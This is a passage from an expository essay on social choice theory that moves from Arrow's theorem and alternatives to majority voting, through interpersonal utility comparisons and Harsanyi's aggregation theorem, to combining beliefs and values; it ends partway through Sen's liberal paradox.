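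But nobody can guarantee in advance that people's orderings will be single-peaked. Holliday and Kelley point out that a democracy can't write into its constitution that an election is void if the ballots fail a mathematical test. List, Luskin and colleagues found that deliberation seems to bring orderings closer to being single-peaked, but it doesn't make everyone's ordering fit. A resident who cares more about learning than cost also has no reason to arrange the buildings by price.

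In 1954 the economist James Buchanan questioned why a society, which is not a person, should have a coherent ordering at all. Arrow later answered that without one, a choice can depend on the path people take to it, as the district's choice depended on the order of the votes. But avoiding this dependence doesn't require a complete and transitive ordering. It is enough for strict preference to be transitive, even if indifference is not. Society could then be indifferent between x and y and between y and z but still prefer x to z.

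Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that, under Arrow's other conditions, this change only replaces the dictator with an oligarchy. Society prefers x to y whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any of them strictly prefers y to x. If all three residents are oligarchs, each has a veto and the council has to treat the three buildings as tied. An even weaker requirement rules out only cycles of strict preference, but Blau and Deb proved in 1977 that vetoes remain if the method also treats all options alike and never counts extra support against an option. If a town is choosing among three buildings, then no matter how its residents are divided into three blocs, at least one bloc will have a veto.

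For example, a town could rank x above y only if more than two-thirds of those with a preference favoured x. This rules out cycles among three options, but in the district each majority is exactly two-thirds, so the rule ties every pair. Ruling out cycles among ten options requires raising the threshold to nine-tenths.

Society could also leave some pairs unranked. Under a unanimity rule, it ranks x at least as high as y only if everyone does. The resulting partial ranking is transitive and meets independence, but the rule gives everyone a veto and would leave the district's three buildings unranked. Someone who agrees with Raz that some goods are incomparable may not mind gaps in a ranking, but these gaps come from disagreement between people, not from the goods themselves. They would appear even if the clinic were plainly better and only one resident denied it.

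### The Borda count

Voting theorists have more often given up independence. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. Suppose that three residents rank clinic, school, park and two rank school, park, clinic. The clinic gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and the school gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so the school wins. If the two then change their ranking to school, clinic, park, the clinic gains a point from each of them and wins by 8 to 7. The winner changes even though, in both cases, the same three residents prefer the clinic to the school and the other two prefer the school.

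Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that this isn't a defect. Among people who rank the school above the clinic, those who put the park between them probably prefer the school more strongly than those who put the park last. Maskin proves that this holds on average if an observer has no advance information that distinguishes the options. The park's position is therefore evidence of how strongly people feel about the other two options, but under independence, society must ignore that evidence.

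Maskin accepts that independence serves a good purpose by stopping weak candidates from spoiling elections. In an example he adapts from the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. If only first places count, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. Maskin proposes a modified condition that still prevents such spoiling. Society may change its ranking of x and y only if someone changes either which of the two they prefer or how many other options they place between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only voting method that meets this condition along with several others that nearly all familiar methods meet. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite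 numbers.

Maskin's argument is weakest when someone has an interest in which options are listed. Suppose an official who wants the school adds a second, nearly identical park. The three residents now rank clinic, school, first park, second park, and the other two rank school, first park, second park, clinic. With three points for a first place, the school's lead grows from 7–6 to 12–9, although nobody feels any more strongly about the clinic than before. An observer who knew that the parks were nearly identical would not draw Maskin's inference, but the Borda count still scores the rankings as if it were valid. Under the count, one person who ranks an option two places above another also exactly cancels out two people who rank the same options one place apart in the opposite order, and nothing in their orderings shows that this is fair.

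The political scientist Gerry Mackie (not J. L. Mackie, who doubted objective values) has a simpler objection to independence: it is odd to treat a candidate on the ballot as irrelevant to the comparison of two others. In the American presidential election of 2000, it was reasonable to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln when comparing Bush with Gore, because Lincoln was not running. But independence also requires society to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was.

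Holliday and Kelley try to keep what is right about independence. In their model, one option's advantage over another depends only on how people rank those two, but the standard that advantage must meet can also depend on how they rank the other options. If two residents rank clinic, school, park and the third ranks school, clinic, park, the clinic's two-to-one lead over the school is enough to rank the clinic higher. In the district's cycle the clinic has the same lead over the school, but it can't be enough, because the school leads the park and the park leads the clinic by the same margin.

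One method that fits this model is Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit defend in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020). It disregards the narrowest victory in each cycle. Suppose that 40 residents share Ana's ordering, 35 share Ben's and 25 share Cleo's. The clinic beats the school by 65 to 35, the school beats the park by 75 to 25, and the park beats the clinic by 60 to 40. Split Cycle discards the park's victory, so the clinic is undefeated and wins, although 60 of the 100 residents still prefer the park. The method weakens both independence and the demand for a social ordering, and Holliday and Pacuit show that neither change would be enough by itself. When the three groups are of equal size, every victory is equally narrow, so Split Cycle discards them all and the council has to break the tie another way.

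Each of these methods uses only people's orderings. If residents could grade each building as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, the council could rank the buildings by their median grades. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this method satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his framework had left it out. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If one resident calls a building "good" when another with the same opinion would call it "poor", the grades carry no more information than the orderings, and a similar impossibility result applies. Similarly, using the strength of people's preferences helps only if someone can compare one person's gain with another's loss.

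### When a group agrees on the reasons but not the conclusion

Groups also have to combine judgements about facts and values, and these can conflict in a way that resembles Condorcet's paradox. Suppose the council builds the clinic and makes regular check-ups compulsory. A year later, it asks three assessors whether life in the district has improved. It counts life as improved only if health rose and freedom was kept.

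| | Health rose | Freedom was kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of assessors can agree that health rose, and a majority can agree that freedom was kept, while a majority denies that both happened. The group's judgements are then inconsistent even though each assessor's are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in panels of judges in 1986, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit later generalised it as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 List and Pettit proved a theorem, much like Arrow's, that for questions with this structure no method can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, give each person equal weight, settle every proposition by the same rule and always return a complete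 and consistent set of judgements.

The council could have the assessors vote on each criterion and work out the conclusion from the results, which would give the verdict that life has improved, or have them vote only on the conclusion, which would give the opposite verdict. Voting on the criteria gives the council reasons it can publish and apply again next year, but it can produce a verdict that nobody believes. Suppose there is a third criterion, income, and each assessor thinks the district failed on a different one of the three. Every criterion then passes by two votes to one, so the council announces an improvement, although all three assessors think there was none. Voting on the conclusion avoids this but may leave the council without a consistent explanation for its verdict.

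A single person who values several things can run into the original paradox. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that people have cyclic preferences because they prefer whichever option is better on more criteria. If an official ranks the clinic, school and park in Ana's order for health, Ben's for learning and Cleo's for enjoyment, counting criteria in this way will give her the same cycle as the voters. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral criteria as it does to people. A person could have had other preferences, but a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way, so a method for weighing criteria need not handle every possible combination of rankings. This seems right as a reply to the theorem, but it doesn't help the official, whose actual criteria produce a cycle. She needs to decide how much each criterion matters, not just count how many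 favour each building.

### Honest rankings

The council also has to rely on people to report their orderings truthfully. In the Borda example, suppose the two residents who want the school prefer the clinic to the park. If they report this, the clinic will win by 8 to 7. If they rank the park second instead, the school will win by 7 to 6. The other three could respond by falsely ranking the school last, which would give the clinic 6 points, the park 5 and the school 4. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly answered that his scheme was meant for honest people.

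Other methods have the same weakness. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about methods that always pick a single winner, when at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order. Under any such method, either one person always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a direct proof that follows the same pattern as the proof of Arrow's theorem, in which a group's power first spreads and then contracts to one person.

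The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show that lying is usually worthwhile. The two residents need a good idea of how the others will vote, which they would seldom have in a large town. If everyone's ordering is single-peaked and the council builds the median favourite, nobody can gain by lying. But if a council asks residents to rank their values and tells them the answers will decide how it spends its money, it can't assume the rankings are honest.

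### Is there a will of the people?

The political scientist William Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that democracy can't be government by the will of the people, because no such will exists. Different voting methods can pick different winners from the same ballots, and politicians can exploit cycles by controlling the agenda or raising new issues. Riker still valued elections, mainly because they let citizens remove officials.

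In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie replied that cycles are rare in practice. He re-examined the historical cases presented by Riker and others, including Riker's account of American politics before the Civil War, and argued that almost none was a real cycle. The records seldom contain anyone's complete ordering, so both sides had to reconstruct preferences from votes and speeches. But Mackie's general claim is plausible. If three people rank three options at random, with no ties, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations give a cycle, and for a very large electorate the proportion is about 9%. Real voters don't rank options at random, and cycles become rarer still when voters share a view of what an issue is about.

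Disputes over how to divide money are an important exception, because much of politics is about who gets what. Suppose three neighbourhoods of equal size share £100,000 and each wants as much as possible. In a majority vote, a division of 60, 40 and 0 (in thousands) loses to one of 0, 60 and 40, because the second and third neighbourhoods both gain. That loses to 40, 0 and 60, which in turn loses to 60, 40 and 0. Whatever the division, some two neighbourhoods can both gain by taking money from the third. Mackie's reassurance therefore applies better to shared questions, such as whether to have a clinic, than to questions of distribution, such as whose street it should be on.

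Riker's argument also doesn't depend entirely on cycles. The five residents' rankings in the Borda example contained no cycle, but majority voting chose the clinic and the Borda count chose the school. Both are reasonable ways to find out what the five want as a group. However, this only shows that the popular will is sometimes indeterminate. If every resident ranked the gold statue of the mayor last, any sensible method would put it last, and it would be strange to call that result an artefact of the voting system. Riker goes too far in concluding from hard cases that there is never a popular will.

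The mathematician Donald Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, calls the conclusion of Arrow's theorem "benign and innocuous". He attributes it to the information lost when society looks at each pair of options separately. In the district, each pair was decided by two votes to one. The totals would be the same if two residents had the incoherent preference for clinic over school, school over park and park over clinic, and the third had all three preferences reversed. A method that uses only the separate pairs can't distinguish residents with coherent preferences from residents with incoherent ones, so its result is sometimes incoherent too. This explains well why independence causes so much trouble, but it doesn't settle which of the methods that use more information the council should adopt, and those methods can produce different rankings.

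A common will is also different from a common good. An objective-list theorist can think the clinic would do the district the most good even though the residents' preferences form a cycle. Arrow's theorem gives her no reason to change her mind, because she did not base her ranking on their preferences.

### Does the theorem apply to judgements of welfare?

Some economists made a similar point. In 1938 Abram Bergson introduced the idea of a social welfare function, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1940s. It ranks the possible states of an economy by explicit ethical values, while respecting people's preferences about their own lives. Arrow's theorem seemed to show that any such function must be dictatorial. Ian Little objected in 1952 that Arrow had confused a judgement about welfare with a procedure for making decisions. He also rejected the requirement that society's rankings before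 and after a change in people's tastes be related in a particular way, since after such a change we have "a new world and a new order". Samuelson agreed that the theorem belonged to "mathematical politics", and insisted that a welfare function needs only the one set of preferences people actually have.

In the 1970s several theorists answered Samuelson with versions of the theorem that use only one set of preferences. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires society to treat two pairs of options alike if people's preferences between x and y follow the same pattern as their preferences between z and w. Samuelson ridiculed this condition with an example in which person 1 has 100 chocolates and person 2 has none. Suppose it would be better to move one chocolate to person 2. Person 1 opposes the move and person 2 favors it. They would have the same preferences about moving all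 100, so neutrality implies that moving all of them would also be better.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, conclude that Samuelson was right to reject the theorem but often gave the wrong reason. They argue that the number of sets of preferences is irrelevant, because Bergson and Samuelson wanted a welfare function for any society, whatever its members' preferences. The important question is whether to accept independence or neutrality, and they find no good argument for either as a condition on judgements about how to distribute goods.

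They also give a welfare function that uses only people's orderings and has no dictator. Suppose Ann and Bob share ten loaves and ten bottles of wine. Ann has six loaves and three bottles, and would be just as happy with four of each, which is 40% of everything. Bob has the rest, and would be just as happy with 55% of everything. The function scores the division by the lower figure, 0.40. In symbols, if Ω is the total stock and λᵢ is the fraction of Ω that person i finds exactly as good as what they have, the score is the smallest λᵢ. If Bob gives Ann some wine, so that her figure rises to 45% and his falls to 50%, the score rises to 0.45. This doesn't require comparing Ann's happiness with Bob's. The function violates independence, because its ranking of two divisions depends on how Ann and Bob feel about bundles that contain the same fraction of every good, which may not be among the options.

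The example refutes the claim that welfare economists must choose between a dictator and comparisons of utility. But it settles the conflict between Ann and Bob with a strong value judgement, that the person with the smallest equivalent share always takes priority, however much others would lose. It also measures everyone against the same bundle of bread and wine, and a bundle with more wine could reverse who counts as worse off. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that no complete ranking of social states is possible without judgements about distribution. They criticise Bergson and Samuelson for leaving those judgements so open that their function was useless for policy. So a council could rank its options consistently in this way only after someone had chosen the standard of fairness, and the residents' orderings would not show which standard to choose.

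## Can one person's gain be weighed against another's loss?

To say whether the clinic or the park would do more good overall, the council has to compare gains to different people. People do this all the time. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) describes someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Economists also made such comparisons freely until the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that they were value judgements and had no place in economic science.

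### Robbins's objection

Robbins (1932), in *The Significance of Economic Science*, attacked a popular argument for redistribution. The argument was that the more money people have, the less they value an extra pound, so a rich person values a pound less than a poor person does, and moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction as long as production doesn't fall much. Robbins accepted that each person's own needs have an order of importance, but denied that we can infer from this how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If economists disagree about whether A prefers bread to tea, they can ask A or watch what A buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, they have no way to find out. A can't look into B's mind, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction.

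Western democracies set taxes on the assumption that people in similar circumstances got equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins accepted this as a convenient assumption but thought nobody could prove it. If someone claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one, others could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. Robbins therefore called such comparisons "essentially normative", though he didn't want governments to stop making them. His *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, calls the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

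John Harsanyi, who did more than anyone to revive these comparisons, replied that people's tastes have causes, such as genes, upbringing and experience. If the same psychological laws apply to everyone, person i's utility (here, the satisfaction i gets) is Uᵢ = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ is i's circumstances, Rᵢ is i's psychological traits, and the function V is the same for everybody. Nobody knows V, so people will make mistakes, especially about those whose background is very different from theirs, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. Harsanyi conceded that some cases may be impossible to judge, such as whether the admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they say.

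He is right that ignorance doesn't make a question meaningless. However, laws that only predicted people's choices would not settle the dispute about caste, because we would predict the same choices if we multiplied all the upper caste's numbers by ten. To reject the claim, we have to assume that people with similar bodies and similar behaviour have similar feelings. That is a very reasonable assumption about toothache, and it isn't a value judgement. It is less useful to a desire theorist, for whom well-being may involve no feeling at all. Robbins also argued that even if we could measure total satisfaction, it would not follow that the government ought to increase it.

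### Comparing levels and comparing gains

"Who is worse off?" and "who would gain more?" are different questions, and someone might be able to answer only one of them. Suppose these numbers represent how good each building would be for two residents:

| | Clinic | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 |

A council that gives priority to the worst off compares the lowest number in each column and picks the clinic, because 3 is more than 2. This rule is called maximin. A utilitarian council adds up each column and picks the park, by 11 to 9.

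Maximin requires only comparable levels, meaning that the council can tell who is better off than whom. If it replaced 2, 3, 6 and 9 with 0, 5, 6 and 9, without changing their order, maximin would still pick the clinic. But the totals would now be 11 for the clinic and 9 for the park, so utilitarianism would switch to the clinic. Adding up requires comparable differences instead. If the council added 10 to both of Ana's original numbers, her gain from the clinic would still be 1 and Ben's gain from the park would still be 3, so the park would still have the higher total, 21 to 19. Maximin would now pick the park too, because Ben would be worse off than Ana.

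Harsanyi thought that most everyday comparisons, like the one about the concert ticket, are of gains or losses in well-being. He also showed that anyone who can measure gains within each life and compare levels of well-being between lives can compare gains between lives. If Ana and Ben are equally well off in their different situations, and each moves to a new situation where they are again equally well off, then Ana's gain equals Ben's.

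Having the information, however precise, doesn't settle which rule to use. Maximin rules out a change that lowers Ana from 3 to 2, even if it raises Ben from 6 to 600. Adding up allows a change that lowers Ana to 0 if Ben gains slightly more than she loses. Many people find both results hard to accept.

### Are comparisons necessary?

Arrow at first took his theorem about combining rankings to mean that, without interpersonal comparisons, the only ways to get a social ranking from people's tastes were to impose one or obey a dictator. Sen strengthened this reading in 1970 by proving that the impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare those strengths between people. In the 1970s it became almost a motto that social choice requires either interpersonal comparisons or a dictator.

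Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains why theorists later abandoned the motto, and then defends a revised version of it. The Borda count is one counterexample, since it uses only people's orderings and has no dictator. Relative utilitarianism is another. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then adds them up:

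sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minimum of uᵢ) / (maximum of uᵢ − minimum of uᵢ)

The rescaling removes the units, so nobody has to know whether Ana's are the same size as Ben's. Both methods avoid the impossibility result by giving up Arrow's independence condition.

A third method keeps independence. If each person's utilities are positive and have a real zero, society can multiply them instead of adding them. Multiplying all of Ana's numbers by ten would multiply every option's score by ten and leave the ranking unchanged. In the table, the clinic and the park tie at 18 because Ana would be 50% better off with the clinic than with the park, and the reverse is true for Ben.

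Baccelli argues that all these methods still compare something. The Borda count compares how many options people place below a given one, relative utilitarianism compares where an option falls between each person's worst and best, and multiplying compares proportional gains. Fleurbaey and Mongin's rule for sharing bread and wine compares fractions of the total stock. So Baccelli's revised claim is that any acceptable method must compare either people's welfare or some other information about them. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had dismissed a similar claim as not very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something.

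The claim doesn't settle what the council should compare, but it helps the council question any method that seems to avoid the problem. Suppose the clinic would save one resident's life and the park would give another a nicer walk to work. If those are the only two options, relative utilitarianism scores each resident's preferred option 1 and the other 0, so the options tie. Counting the difference between best and worst equally for both residents is a convention much like the one Robbins described in taxation, and it is a bad one in this case.

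### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi tried to derive the utilitarian practice of adding up from assumptions that mention no adding up at all. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities that everyone accepts. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes.
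2. Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, W.
3. Society respects unanimity. If everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does society, and if some people find one better and nobody finds it worse, society ranks it higher.

The conclusion is that society's utility, W, is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, W = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a positive weight. The formula omits a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

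A case with two people shows why. Suppose W is 0 when Ana and Ben both have utility 0, w₁ when Ana has 1 and Ben has 0, and w₂ when Ben has 1 and Ana has 0. We can find W(1, 1), the value when both have 1, by comparing two tosses of a fair coin. In the split toss, Ana gets 1 on heads and Ben gets 1 on tails. In the shared toss, both get 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Ana and Ben each expect ½ from either toss, so both are indifferent between the two, and by the third assumption society must be too. By the second assumption, society values the split toss at ½w₁ + ½w₂ and the shared toss at ½W(1, 1), so W(1, 1) = w₁ + w₂. The same reasoning with other probabilities and amounts gives W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

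The split toss is certain to leave one person better off than the other, while the shared toss never does. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake may therefore prefer the shared toss, although neither Ana nor Ben does. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second assumption in 1967. If Ana and Ben have equal weights, W is the same whether we give a benefit to Ana or toss a coin for it. Yet the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

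Even if we accept its assumptions, the theorem doesn't supply the weights. A person's utilities have no natural unit, so we could multiply all of Ana's by ten, divide her weight by ten and get the same ranking. "Give everyone equal weight" therefore means nothing until somebody puts Ana's and Ben's utilities on a common scale, which requires an interpersonal comparison. Sen also pointed out that the theorem covers one set of preferences at a time, so the weights might change whenever people's preferences did (Baccelli and Pivato, 2020, *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*). Mongin later proved versions in which the weights stay fixed.

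Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism gets closer to equal weights. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each member of society and asked what that observer would prefer. If the observer maximises expected utility, everyone counts equally. But the observer has to compare being Ana with being Ben to form a preference, so the argument relies on comparisons between people. Rawls, who used a similar device, thought that people who didn't know their own position would follow maximin.

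### Do Harsanyi's numbers measure well-being?

Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities that represent preferences between gambles. Sen and later the economist John Weymark objected that these utilities may not measure well-being. The resident from the earlier example is indifferent between the school for certain and a 40% chance of the clinic, so the school has a utility of 4 on a scale where the clinic has 10. But perhaps the school would add only a quarter as much to her well-being as the clinic, or 2.5 on the same scale, and its utility is higher because she dislikes risk.

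The difference could matter a lot. If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, raising someone's well-being from 1 to 4 increases their utility by 1, and so does raising it from 81 to 100. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula would count a gain of 3 for a badly off person the same as a gain of 19 for someone thriving. Many people would welcome that result, but it isn't what Bentham meant by adding up.

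Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies on Harsanyi's behalf that the objection assumes too much by supposing that "well-being" already referred to a definite quantity, which utilities could match or fail to match. Greaves thinks the word was partly indeterminate before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing settled exactly how much better. Harsanyi was then free to propose a precise meaning and ask whether utilitarianism, so understood, was true, which makes the dispute mostly about the meaning of a word.

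This seems persuasive if well-being is satisfied desire, because it is hard to say what "twice as satisfied" would mean apart from what people would risk or give up. It is less persuasive for a hedonist like Bentham, who can say that two hours of the same pleasure contain twice as much of it as one hour, whatever gambles anyone would accept. Even if Greaves is right, the council should not assume that a resident who takes few risks gains more from the safe option than her bolder neighbour does, because Greaves sets aside comparisons between people.

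### When people disagree about the facts as well

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone accepts, but real policies seldom do. Suppose the council is considering a new road that will bring customers to either the north end of town, where Ana has a shop, or the south end, where Ben has his. Let E be the event that the customers go north. Assume for the sake of argument that the council can compare the two shopkeepers' gains and losses.

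| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Result if E happens | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Result if E doesn't happen | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Expected result | +0.6 | +0.6 | |

Ana expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. Ben expects 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.6. Both want the road, so by the Pareto principle the council should build it. But their gains and losses total −2 whatever happens, so the council can tell that the road does more harm than good without knowing where the customers will go, unless it counts one shopkeeper more than three times as heavily as the other.

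Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement "spurious unanimity" when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an outside body with money for a bridge should not treat this agreement as a case for building it, because a preference is only as good as the reasons behind it, and these reasons conflict.

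The people in these examples can all be rational. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, rational people may start with different probabilities for the same events. Mongin shows that if two such people have different probabilities and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they would agree spuriously on infinitely many choices.

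He concludes only that the agreement is no reason to build the bridge, not that the bridge should stay unbuilt. He also distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, so a vote by Ana and Ben for the road might still make the decision legitimate.

### Can society combine beliefs and values?

An obvious way to decide about the road is to form a collective belief about where the customers will go and a collective judgement of what is at stake, then calculate from the two. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that a group can't generally combine beliefs and values separately, respect every unanimous preference and avoid a dictator at the same time. Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 by requiring society's preferences to satisfy Savage's axioms. If people differ enough in both beliefs and values, respecting unanimous strict preferences makes one person a dictator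 over society's beliefs or over its values. A stronger version of the Pareto principle rules out every method.

To approve the road, for example, the council would have to give one shopkeeper more than three times the other's weight and also assign a probability above 75% to that shopkeeper's favourite outcome. Other projects that Ana and Ben agree on would push the council further in the same direction, until it had adopted one person's beliefs or values entirely.

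If spurious unanimity causes the trouble, the natural response is to stop deferring to it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing (fatally) at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because they hold incompatible beliefs about the odds. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter to the choice.

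From this weaker condition they prove that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities a weighted sum of individual probabilities. Surprisingly, a rule about agreed probabilities determines how to combine disputed ones. The proof starts with events that everyone gives a 50% chance. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if such an event happens and winning it if it doesn't, so society must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a 50% chance. With enough of these events, averaging individual probabilities is the only consistent way to set society's other probabilities. If the council gives Ana and Ben equal weight, it assigns E a probability of 0.5 and rejects the road.

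Averaging can be a poor way to use what people know, though. To adapt an example of Mongin's, suppose that a tenth of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew black will say 90%. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The two would have worked this out too if they had heard each other's answers, which is a good reason to let people exchange information before averaging their opinions.

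### Beliefs that change

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds another fault in averaging. The result can depend on whether a group averages before or after it learns something. In his version of the duel, there are three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or they are equally strong but the second has a better weapon. The first man gives these probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%. The second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%, and doesn't mind dying. Both then learn that the second man has no better weapon.

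If the group had averaged the original probabilities, it would have had 50%, 10% and 40%. Ruling out the weapon then raises the first man's chance of winning to 50 ÷ 60, or about 83%. If each man instead revises his own beliefs first, they reach about 94% and 50%, which average 72%. When the two men's values are averaged, the duel is slightly better than no duel at 83% but worse at 72%. The group's verdict therefore depends on whether it averages the probabilities before or after ruling out the weapon.

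Dietrich proves that only one kind of rule avoids this, assuming that the result varies smoothly with people's preferences and that society respects unanimity at least when everyone shares all the same beliefs. The rule still takes a weighted sum of people's utilities, but it multiplies their probabilities. Society's probability for each possible state s is proportional to p₁(s)^β₁ × p₂(s)^β₂ × …, where the β's are the weights of people's beliefs and add up to 1. With equal weights, the duellists' group gets about 80% whichever order it uses.

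His condition on unanimity is weaker than that of Gilboa and colleagues because people can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. For example, everyone may believe that leaving the European Union will damage the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers said it would and were right, and others because they think the advisers said it wouldn't and were wrong.

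The multiplying rule can also solve the puzzle of the urn. If each person reports a probability for every possible pair of draws, the only pair that both think possible is two white balls, so the rule gives it 100%. But if they report only the chances of an even and an odd number, the rule gives 10%, just as averaging does. Dietrich acknowledges that dividing the possibilities more finely can change the result of multiplying but not of averaging. Multiplying has another drawback for public decisions, because if one person whose beliefs have any weight gives a possibility zero probability, society has to rule it out too. That is dangerous when the person is dogmatic, though sensible when they have seen the evidence.

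### Beliefs that are not exact

Most residents couldn't say whether the chance of the road helping the north end is 60% or 70%. In recent models, people can hold a range of probabilities and judge one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range. This makes agreement somewhat easier. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that society can respect unanimous judgements and still give everyone's values some weight if at least one probability falls within everyone's range.

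Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask how society should decide when people withhold judgment. They consider the principle that if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, society shouldn't either. This principle can produce spurious unanimity even among people with identical beliefs. Suppose two politicians both think the chance of a certain event is somewhere between 20% and 80%. A reform would give the first politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the second the reverse, while the status quo gives both 0. If the chance is 80%, the first expects 30 × 0.8 − 70 × 0.2 = 10 from the reform. The second expects the same if the chance is 20%. So neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, and by the principle society can't either, even though the reform gives the two a combined loss of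 40 whether or not the event happens.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that under this principle society can give weight to more than one person's values only if those people share a single exact probability. Otherwise only one person's values count. They propose applying the principle only where people's values don't conflict over the outcomes at stake. Society's utility is then again a weighted sum, and its range of probabilities has to reflect every combination of the probabilities that individuals find plausible. If one person thinks the chance is between 60% and 80% and another thinks it is between 20% and 30%, society's range must include some figure from 30% to 60%.

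A society with a range of probabilities often can't rank two options, but the council still has to decide about the road. It could rank options by the lowest expected total across the range, which favours caution, or give some weight to the highest as well. The residents' beliefs and values don't determine how cautious the council should be, just as they don't determine the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

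## Should wishes about how other people live be counted?

A resident who never goes to the park may still want the council to lock it on Sundays because she thinks her neighbours should be in church. Methods that combine rankings treat her wish the same way as her neighbour's wish to play football there. Sen showed in 1970 that when such wishes are counted, even a tiny amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer whatever everyone prefers.

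### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagined two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Later writers call them Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased to see Prude have to. From best to worst, they rank the options like this:

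- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it

Suppose each man has one small right. If the choice is between his reading the book and nobody's reading it, society has to go along with his preference. Then:

1. Society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", because Lewd does.
2. Society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", because Prude does.
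3. Society ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", because both men do.

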